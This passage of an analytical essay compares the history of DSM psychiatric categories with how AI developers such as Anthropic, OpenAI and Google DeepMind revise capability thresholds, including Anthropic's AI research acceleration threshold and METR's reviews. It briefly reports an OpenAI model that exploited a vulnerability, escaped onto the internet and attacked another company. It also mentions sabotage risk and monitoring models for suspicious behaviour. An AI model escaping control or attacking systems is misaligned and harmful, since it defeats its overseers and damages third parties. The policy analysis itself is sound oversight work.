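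David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that the results showed clinicians were "comfortable using these new criteria". Earlier that year, task force leaders had argued that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. Spitzer and two colleagues objected in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, that accepting such values would be a step backward. They pointed out that doctors studying skin lesions in children had called agreement of about 0.4 "poor".

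Whether 0.28 is acceptable depends on what people do with the diagnosis. A family doctor who sees a depressed patient every month can correct a first impression, but an insurer that refuses a claim may look at the diagnosis only once. Regier and colleagues acknowledge that a single assessment may not be enough for some disorders. A company with an unreliable level scheme could likewise have a second reviewer check any rating that triggers an expensive duty.

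The APA did not treat the trial results as binding. It dropped mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, on which clinicians had agreed no more often than chance would predict. But it added disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for children with severe and persistent irritability, even though its kappa was 0.25 overall and 0.06 and 0.11 at two of the three trial sites. Psychiatrists wanted an alternative to diagnosing those children with bipolar disorder, and the APA gave that need more weight than the poor agreement.

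### Agreement without validity

Many of the people behind DSM-III expected agreement among clinicians to lead to validity. In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence for a diagnosis: a clear clinical description, laboratory findings, separation from other disorders, a consistent course over time, and a tendency to run in families. They expected the five to converge on the same groups of patients. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial, still described reliability as "the first test of validity".

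Passing that test is not enough because, as Regier and colleagues note, clinicians could agree perfectly about who has a fever and still group people with quite different diseases together. For many psychiatric disorders, the other evidence did not converge. Hyman describes families in which one member has schizophrenia, another has bipolar disorder and a third has something in between.

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, proposed a strict test for disorders that psychiatrists define by symptoms. Such a disorder is valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from its neighbours and from normality, meaning that few people have symptoms in between. If there is no such gap between depression and anxiety, for example, the boundary between them is only a convenience. Most attempts to find these gaps had failed, though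 Kendell and Jablensky stressed that researchers had rarely done the right kind of study.

They also argued that a category can be useful without being valid. A diagnosis has *utility* if it provides important information beyond its definition, such as who will recover or which drug will help. Utility depends on the user, so the concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer or a geneticist.

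The checklists also grouped people who had little in common. A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine symptoms, so two patients with it may share only one. At least one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest, which leaves 227 possible combinations. Argyriou, Prestigiacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection*, cite a study in which 1,500 patients met the criteria in 170 different ways.

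Small differences in wording can also change who gets a diagnosis. Hyman cites a comparison of DSM-IV with ICD-10, which was meant to identify much the same patients. Their criteria agreed for 83% of people with a depressive episode but only 35% of those with post-traumatic stress disorder. Two clinicians using the same manual might still have agreed about nearly all of these patients.

### How categories steered research

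Hyman mainly complained that psychiatrists had come to treat these categories as real entities. Most scientists knew that the DSM was a provisional guide, he wrote, but its diagnoses still limited the questions they could ask, a situation he called an "epistemic prison". The expert panels that reviewed grant applications for NIMH almost always required DSM criteria, and journals usually did too. As director, Hyman worried about spending large sums on projects that never questioned the categories.

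Many patients with schizophrenia remain disabled because the illness affects their memory and attention, and existing drugs do little for those symptoms. By the late 1990s scientists had some promising leads, but DSM-IV did not include cognitive problems among the criteria for schizophrenia. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, treated the manual as the scientific consensus and would not on its own accept those problems as a target for new drugs. Government officials, academics and drug companies had to hold a series of special meetings to find a way around this.

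Drug trials had a related problem because companies usually tested drugs on people with a single, "pure" disorder, who may be a minority of those who need treatment. A large trial with more typical patients found that depression treatments worked less well in people who also had symptoms such as anxiety.

Grant reviewers wanted studies that others could repeat, and the FDA wanted a definition that doctors accepted. Nobody in these cases set out to protect a bad category. A funder could unintentionally do something similar with agents by supporting only studies that sort them by a published scale. Researchers would then collect plenty of data about Level 3 agents but very little that could show whether Level 3 is a sensible group.

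Hyman thought the rough categories had picked out something real. Schizophrenia affects about 1% of people but about 9% of those who have a sibling with it, and doctors have described similar groups of symptoms in different countries and centuries. But the manual drew the boundaries between categories much more sharply than the evidence supported.

Thomas Insel, the next permanent director of NIMH, acted on the complaint. In *Transforming Diagnosis* (Insel, 2013), a blog post published a few weeks before DSM-5, he called the manual "at best, a dictionary" and compared diagnosis by symptoms to classifying heart disease by the type of chest pain. He announced that NIMH would move its research away from DSM categories, so a clinical trial might include everyone at a mood clinic rather than only those who met the criteria for major depression. Insel wanted researchers to use the Research Domain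 Criteria (RDoC) instead, a framework NIMH had begun developing a few years earlier.

### Workable categories and their rivals

Kendell and Jablensky denied that most psychiatric diagnoses were valid, but they argued that clinicians with patients to treat could not wait for a better classification. The categories give clinicians access to decades of research on similar patients, and most clinicians "would be hard put to cope without them". Insel had written that RDoC was not yet a clinical tool, though Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* criticized him in its headline for replacing the manual "With Nothing". Two weeks after the post, he and Jeffrey Lieberman, the APA's president-elect, said in a joint statement that the research would take years to change diagnosis and treatment (the statement is reproduced in Dx Revision Watch's *NIMH Director issues joint statement with APA President-elect*,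 2013).

RDoC organises research by basic functions, such as responding to threats or rewards, that range from normal to disordered. Researchers study each function at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and patients' own reports. A study of how people respond to rewards might therefore include patients with depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, along with healthy people.

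NIMH did come to fund more research that cuts across diagnoses. In *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) used a language model to classify 8,897 grants awarded between 2003 and 2023. The share of grants for such research rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year. These grants led to more publications than others but were less likely to lead to a patent. The period begins six years before RDoC, so NIMH's new policy may not explain the whole increase. Publication and patent counts are also weak evidence of whether patients benefited.

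Patients have had little direct benefit from RDoC so far. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues) reports that regulators have not approved any treatment explicitly developed on RDoC principles. The drug aticaprant came closest. An early trial tested it on people who had lost the ability to feel pleasure, whatever their mood or anxiety diagnosis. It increased activity in a brain region involved in reward and eased their symptoms. Later trials tested it as an add-on treatment for major depression, a DSM category. Its developer halted the final-stage trial in March 2025 because the drug did not seem to be working.

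Magaraggia and colleagues partly blame aticaprant's failure on a system that still expects companies to seek drug approval for a diagnosis. They may be right, but many psychiatric drugs do well in small trials and fail in large ones, so aticaprant may not work well enough.

RDoC's own categories may also need correcting. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (2025) compared them with brain-scan data and found that a revised set of domains fitted the data better. The revised set split one RDoC domain in two and added a general domain for activity common to many tasks.

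The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) is closer to something a clinician could use. A group of psychologists and psychiatrists began building it in 2015 from data on which symptoms tend to occur together. They arranged more than 100 narrow traits and symptoms, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, under six broad headings. A clinician would score a patient on each relevant dimension, much as a doctor records blood pressure, without having to decide whether the patient has one disorder or three.

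The evidence for HiTOP is promising but limited. epocrates' *Symptom-based model bests DSM on recovery prediction* (2026) summarises a study of a nationally representative sample in which HiTOP's dimensions predicted recovery better than DSM diagnoses. Some surveys suggest clinicians prefer dimensions. But Farías Venegas, Varela Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification*, found no conclusive evidence that using HiTOP in clinics improves patients' outcomes. Argyriou and colleagues hope HiTOP will help clinicians choose between therapies, but call the evidence for this preliminary. The first tests of HiTOP's questionnaire, in *Validation of the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology-Self-Report (HiTOP-SR)* (2026), relied on a sample of mostly young women.

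More than a decade after Insel's post, clinicians still diagnose with the DSM or the ICD, which supports the argument that psychiatry needed workable categories in the meantime. But the categories may also have done harm. Hyman argued that they had delayed the research that might have replaced them. People who adopt a rough level scheme for agents could reduce the risk of a similar delay by continuing to fund and publish studies that don't use the levels.

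### Four revisions and who decided them

The APA's Board of Trustees (now its Board of Directors) had the final say on the four revisions below, though members could challenge its decisions. The pressure for change came from very different sources.

**Homosexuality.** The first two editions classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Evidence against this existed by 1957, when the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay men and 30 straight men who were not in treatment. Experts who read the results could not tell which men were gay. Most psychiatrists took little notice until gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. At the 1972 meeting, a gay psychiatrist wore a mask while speaking to protect his career.

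Spitzer, then on the committee responsible for the manual, met the activists and drafted a compromise. He argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function, and that many gay people had neither problem. In December 1973 the trustees voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to remove homosexuality from the manual. Psychoanalysts led by Charles Socarides and Irving Bieber, who considered homosexuality a treatable illness, forced a referendum. In 1974 the members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810.

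The removal was incomplete because the trustees replaced the category with a diagnosis for people distressed by their sexual orientation, and a version of that diagnosis stayed in the manual until 1987. The old category already reflected the values of the people who wrote it, and the activists got psychiatrists to consider evidence that had been available for 16 years. Critics nonetheless often cite the referendum as proof that psychiatric diagnosis is politics.

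The APA added Asperger's disorder to the DSM in 1994 for people with autistic traits whose early language had developed normally. In 2012 Catherine Lord and colleagues published a study of about 2,100 young people at 12 university clinics who had been diagnosed with autism, Asperger's or a third, looser category. The clinic a child attended predicted which diagnosis they received better than the child's own characteristics did. Lord belonged to the DSM-5 work group that proposed combining the three diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder.

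Many people with Asperger's opposed the change because they identified with the name or feared losing services. Some researchers also worried that people would lose services. One group applied the draft criteria to older data and found that only about 61% of people with an autism-related diagnosis would keep one, while a larger study put the figure at 91%. In the field trials of Regier and colleagues, the share of patients with such a diagnosis rose from 23% to 24% at one site and fell from 26% to 19% at the other. Most of the patients who accounted for the fall met the criteria for a new disorder of social communication.

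The trustees approved the combined diagnosis in December 2012. They partly addressed the fear about services by adding a note to the manual that people with a well-established diagnosis under the old criteria should receive the new one. The note did not cover people being assessed for the first time.

**Personality disorders.** At the same meeting, the trustees turned down a more ambitious proposal. DSM-IV had ten personality disorders, and many patients fitted several of them or none. The proposal, from a work group chaired by psychiatrist Andrew Skodol, would have kept six. Clinicians would have rated how severely a patient's personality impaired everyday life, then described the patient using 25 traits, such as impulsivity and suspiciousness.

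Researchers broadly agreed that personality problems vary by degree, but critics found this model too complicated and insufficiently tested. Two members of the work group resigned over it in 2012. In the field trials, the trait-based criteria for borderline personality disorder had a combined kappa of 0.54, but the figures at the two sites were 0.75 and 0.34. The kappa for antisocial personality disorder was only 0.21, and three other disorders had too few patients to give a reliable figure.

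The trustees kept the ten old categories of personality disorder in the main text, to preserve continuity with clinical practice, and put the new model in a section for ideas that needed more study. The model was still in that section in the 2022 revision. By then the World Health Organization had replaced most of its own categories with a rating of severity, so the idea was evidently workable, but the APA had judged the burden of retraining clinicians differently.

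**Prolonged grief disorder** is a diagnosis for adults who still have intense and disabling grief at least a year after a death. The bereavement researcher Holly Prigerson and others had worked on the condition since the 1990s. In a trial that Katherine Shear and colleagues published in 2005, 51% of patients responded to a therapy designed for the condition, compared with 28% for a standard therapy. That was good evidence of utility in Kendell and Jablensky's sense, because the diagnosis helped clinicians choose between treatments.

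In 2013, the trustees had put an earlier version in the section for further study. Prigerson and colleagues then submitted a new proposal with data from several groups of bereaved people, and the APA added the disorder in March 2022. Joanne Cacciatore, a professor of social work who counsels bereaved parents, was among those who objected to treating grief as an illness. The waiting period was partly a response to such critics. The World Health Organization requires only six months, so a widow in her eighth month of severe grief could have the disorder under its system but not under the APA's.

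The two decisions of December 2012 suggest that evidence alone doesn't determine which revisions succeed. Both proposals had respectable research behind them. But clinicians could adopt the autism change by dropping a distinction they had made inconsistently, while the personality model required them to learn a new method of assessment. The grief diagnosis was even easier to adopt because clinicians didn't have to give anything up for it. A level scheme for agents would probably also be easier to extend than to restructure, which is a reason to think hard about its basic design before many people learn it.

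The removal of homosexuality from the DSM depended on people outside psychiatry. The experts most involved with the category were among its firmest defenders, and the people it described had no vote. If only developers and assessors can propose changes to a scheme of agent levels, they may miss faults that are obvious to the workers and customers who deal with the agents.

### How proposals reach the manual now

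Since 2016, anyone has been able to propose a change to the DSM at any time through the APA's website. A steering committee checks whether each proposal has enough evidence to consider and sends promising ones to specialist reviewers. For a new disorder, the proposer must show that clinicians can apply the diagnosis reliably, that it is valid and useful, and that its benefits are likely to outweigh its harms. The APA publishes serious proposals for public comment before its Assembly and board vote on them. Prolonged grief disorder went through this process.

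The process suits changes to one diagnosis at a time but is less suitable for replacing the manual's whole structure, which a separate committee has been considering since 2024. *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026) set out that committee's plan in January, and four more detailed papers appeared with it. *The Future of DSM* (Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026) suggests a four-part structure in which the clinician would record the patient's circumstances and ability to function, any relevant biological findings, a diagnosis as specific or general as the evidence allowed, and symptoms that occur across many disorders.

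The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) reports that the committee wants to rename the DSM the Diagnostic and *Scientific* Manual. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the next edition will be an online "living document", but the APA has set no firm date for it. In May the committee held sessions at the APA's annual meeting to explain its work and gather comments.

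From 1980 to 2013, clinicians using the DSM rated patients on five separate axes, including one for stressful circumstances and one for overall functioning. The APA dropped the axes in DSM-5, but Miller, quoted in Psychiatric Times' *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?*, sees elements of them in the new proposal. That offers some encouragement to people who want to rate agents on several scales instead of giving them one number. But psychiatrists gave up the separate axes even after 33 years of using them, so publishing several scales doesn't guarantee that people will keep filling them in.

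### Where the comparison with agents fails

A psychiatric committee can only describe the patients who exist, and a badly drawn boundary between diagnoses will not make those patients easier to separate. Developers build AI agents, so a regulator can require a clear boundary between permission levels, for example by insisting that every agent either stops before making a payment or declares that it doesn't. Permission levels can therefore pass Kendell and Jablensky's test for a "zone of rarity", which most psychiatric diagnoses cannot.

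The argument that people need workable categories now is also weaker for AI agents. A psychiatrist who rejects the diagnosis of depression still needs a name for the patient's condition to look up treatments, whereas an overseer who rejects "Level 4" can immediately write and apply a rule about specific actions, such as payments or file deletion.

Agents also change much faster than mental illnesses do. The main editions of the DSM have appeared between seven and 19 years apart, but depression stayed much the same between editions, so late corrections were still worth making. Claude Code, by contrast, had a new default for approvals less than eight months after the AI Agent Index recorded the old one. Prolonged grief disorder took more than 20 years to get from the first studies to the manual, and a study of agents that took even five years would describe products that nobody used any more.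 Overseers will have to revise their categories using evidence they can gather more quickly, such as records of incidents and interventions.

Much of that evidence is easy to get, because people can inspect agents in ways they cannot inspect patients. An assessor can read an agent's permissions and action log, and run the same task a hundred times. Two assessors can start from identical copies of the agent. In the DSM-5 trials, a patient might tell the second clinician something the first had not heard, and nobody could rerun the first interview.

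This advantage is largest for an agent's permissions and smallest for its tendencies. A settings file doesn't show how an agent will react when a restriction gets in its way. Assessors have to judge that from behaviour, without an agreed explanation of what causes it, much as psychiatrists do.

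## How AI developers have rewritten their own capability thresholds

AI developers have revised their categories much more often than psychiatrists have. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. GovAI, a group that studies AI policy, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks and that regulators in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. These frameworks classify models rather than finished agents, and each company mostly decides for itself whether its models have reached a threshold.

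### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a developer's description of an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. The developer tests new models for the ability and adds safeguards if a model has it or if the tests can't rule it out. For the biological weapons threshold, Anthropic filters the model's answers, vets users who need exemptions and takes extra precautions against theft of the model.

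Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. A model that capable could do damage inside the company before release.

The tests usually measure a stand-in for the dangerous ability. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic's benchmark for autonomy was a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic later found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best work, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Leaving these out can make a model score below a threshold it could otherwise reach.

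### What the three companies changed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated public log of its revisions and usually gives reasons for them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the second version of the framework. The table lists the main changes, including those to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework up to September 2025.

| Version | Main change | Reason the company gave |
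|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** 1.0, September 2023 | Set up AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which pair dangerous abilities with safeguards | To offer an example for other companies |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Separated thresholds from safeguards; made general autonomy a checkpoint for further testing; extended the testing interval from three months to six | The first year showed a need for flexibility, and rushed tests are worse |
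| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | Called a minor revision |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from recommendations for the industry; added risk reports | One company can't control the total risk if others carry on |
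| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined faster AI research by progress in capabilities, not by researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat better |
| **OpenAI** 1, December 2023 | Set four levels, from low to critical, in categories that included persuasion and model autonomy | To plan for new abilities before they arrived |
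| 2, April 2025 | Dropped the low and medium levels and the persuasion category; replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement; added research categories | To focus on specific risks of severe harm |
| **Google DeepMind** 1, May 2024 | Set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | To prepare before models reached them |
| 2, February 2025 | Dropped autonomy as a separate category; added security recommendations and an approach to deceptive models | Expert advice and experience of using the framework |
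| 3, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation; covered models that might resist human control | Further research and lessons from earlier versions |

All three companies moved away from autonomy as a general category and put more weight on narrower abilities, especially speeding up AI research. OpenAI kept related abilities, such as a model copying itself without help, only as research categories, which The Decoder describes as areas where understanding is limited or the tests aren't good enough. The companies weren't judging autonomy levels for agents, but they had more test results than almost anyone when they chose not to keep a general autonomy scale as a trigger for safeguards.

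Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop distinguishing low from medium risk and focus on whether a model reached High or Critical. The change probably did not reduce protection, because the two lower levels had played no part in OpenAI's practical safety work.

OpenAI's removal of the persuasion category was more controversial. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointed out that the first version's Critical threshold had described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which sounds severe enough to fit. However, OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control", so a reader who compared only the two versions of the Preparedness Framework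 would overestimate what OpenAI had dropped.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. But the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if it had made the model safe enough. The exception for rivals was a bigger change because it made OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor.

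### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic worries about AI that speeds up AI research because every other dangerous ability could then arrive sooner. After the March 2025 revision, a model would reach the lower of two thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them.

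On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for doing an entry-level researcher's job. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had determined that the model was below the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that threshold.

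The evidence Anthropic used that winter was weak. In its discussion of automated research, the company's February risk report drew on an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) reviewed that discussion and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared later. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

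The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. A company with models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost, would meet the threshold. Anthropic can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

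- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- It must be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. At double speed, they would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output might not be enough to double the speed, since researchers could still be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

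### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the private version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

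METR published that review on 5 November together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

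That range is far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 2 would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year and a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement, while factors from 1.3 to 3 would mean anything from 17-fold to 729-fold. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" was consistent with its figures, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean the threshold was still some way off.

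As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its filings showed how its position changed. On 26 October it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on the overall pace of its progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

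### Words that allowed different answers

The word "expect" made that decision possible. The day before, Anthropic had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document it publishes with a model) that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the card concerned one model and the filing concerned the direction of the company's research. But they would seem contradictory to someone who thinks of the threshold as a property of a model.

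Letting expectations count makes sense because test scores reveal a faster trend only after the faster research has happened. If Anthropic waited for a clear trend, its safeguards would be late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts without seeing them. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

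"Plausible" is also easy to misread. The policy applies it to the cause of a doubling, but Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling itself. METR used the same word about whether July's models had crossed the threshold at all. An overseer who required only a plausible case for every condition might have called the threshold met in July, while one who required each condition to be more likely than not would probably have waited.

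The change in baseline matters just as much. Version 3.0 referred to fitting two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Version 3.4 requires double the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose capabilities rose by 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, then by 12 points a year, still without much help from AI. A pace of 20 points a year would meet the old requirement of 16 but not the new one of 24.

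Something like this may have affected the August assessment. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, which would let that faster pace count as part of the baseline. It also thought AI had been a key factor in keeping the pace up since then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and had not seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic reached its own conclusion four days later, and under the policy the company's determination is the one that counts.

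### What Anthropic has to do now

Crossing this threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and better internal searches for ways around its safeguards, along with ambitious security research projects that it had launched by April. The policy has stronger recommendations for the whole industry, including protection against even well-resourced states, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

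A firmer duty requires Anthropic to obtain a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. But Anthropic based its November decision on future models, so it could say that the company has met the threshold while no current model is highly capable, and that the duty doesn't apply yet. METR's reviews show that Anthropic has accepted outside scrutiny voluntarily, but an overseer would still want to know whether the next review is compulsory.

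A stricter commitment applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. Unlike the duty to get an outside review, this commitment can apply to a model that Anthropic only expects to develop. However, it lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and with several strong competitors, Anthropic may never have the evidence needed to trigger it.

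### Limits based on perplexity

Companies have begun to discuss limits on the pace of AI as well as safeguards for individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports on one such plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for laws that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wants laws to require outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

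On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

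Measuring perplexity would avoid most of the arguments over Anthropic's threshold. If companies agreed on a set of unpublished text and a way of dividing it into words, two assessors should get the same score for the same model without having to decide what was plausible.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for completing tasks rather than predicting text. A company near the limit could train its model to carry out longer cyberattacks without improving its text prediction, so perplexity would become a less reliable measure of capability across the industry,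 an example of Goodhart's law.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Kaplan's objection is strong regardless. Perplexity would probably be a very reliable but not very valid measure of danger. Companies could still use it to decide when to run closer tests, as long as they didn't skip those tests because a model scored well.

### Learning, or moving the line

Some of the revisions suggest that companies were learning from evidence, while others suggest that they were changing thresholds as their models approached them.

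Of these revisions, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy looks most like learning. Readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic corrected the text within six weeks. It said the change did not significantly affect the substance. But productivity could double well before progress does, so the clarification made the threshold harder to meet for anyone who had read it as referring to productivity.

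Anthropic's 2024 revision of its policy is hard to judge. After finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months, which may be justified if the tests improve. It also relaxed its policy because it had found that it could not predict confidently enough whether a model was safely below a threshold. Anthropic reported both failures itself.

The timing of version 2.2 looks worse, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model. The standard no longer covered any sophisticated insider or any insider working for a state, whereas the old text had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic may have learned what was practical by trying to meet the standard, but it still made the standard easier to meet just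 before applying it.

Version 3.0 loosened the policy most. Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It withdrew that promise because pausing alone might let the least careful companies set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is reasonable, but it is based on competition rather than any discovery about the dangerous abilities. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That defends Anthropic's candour, but people who had relied on the promise still lost it.

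The best evidence against the more suspicious reading is that Anthropic declared a threshold met in November without first rewriting it. It did so in a document for investors, where an omission could have legal consequences, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. By then, version 3.0 had also made it easier for the company to admit crossing a threshold.

A company can also change a threshold in practice, without rewriting it, by interpreting it narrowly. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, High for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that Critical might require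 a more serious kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system.

OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a later model, which is a cautious way to apply a threshold because it doesn't wait for proof. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not specified its response to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* repeats the complaint and objects that OpenAI certifies itself. The GPT-5.5 system card reports tests by outside organisations for biological and cyber risks, but none for self-improvement.

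The changes to definitions look more like learning, and the changes to what a company must do look more like loosening under pressure, but the public record is too thin to be sure. Anthropic publishes old versions, marked-up changes and its reasons, but readers usually can't see how close its models were to a threshold when it made a change.

A company could fix this by rating its current and soon-to-be-released models under both the old and new wording whenever it revises a threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could have published a table showing where Opus 4.6 and its next internal model stood on AI R&D-4 and on the new threshold. An outside evaluator could check any ratings too sensitive to publish. If revisions repeatedly kept models below a threshold they would otherwise have crossed, that would suggest the company was changing its thresholds to avoid crossing them. If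 revisions showed no such pattern and sometimes required safeguards sooner, it would be more likely that the company was changing its thresholds because of what it had learned.

The company should also write down in advance which results would make it declare a threshold met. Anthropic could do that now for the acceleration it expects by giving an evaluator a dated forecast for its next two models. Once those models exist, the evaluator could report whether the forecast was right.

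## Changing a classification after rules depend on it

Anthropic could replace its AI research threshold in one day because it controlled both the threshold and most of the commitments attached to it. Once other organisations have adopted a category, changing it requires each of them to find and update whatever it built on the old version.

### How one score spreads

In July 2026, the Responsible AI Institute published the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which has three risk tiers. An assessor picks an agent's level on Feng's scale, then scores up to twelve properties, such as reach, reversibility and data sensitivity, from 1 to 3. An agent goes in Tier 3, the highest, if it is rated Level 5 or scores 3 on any property. Otherwise, a score of 2 on any property puts it in Tier 2.

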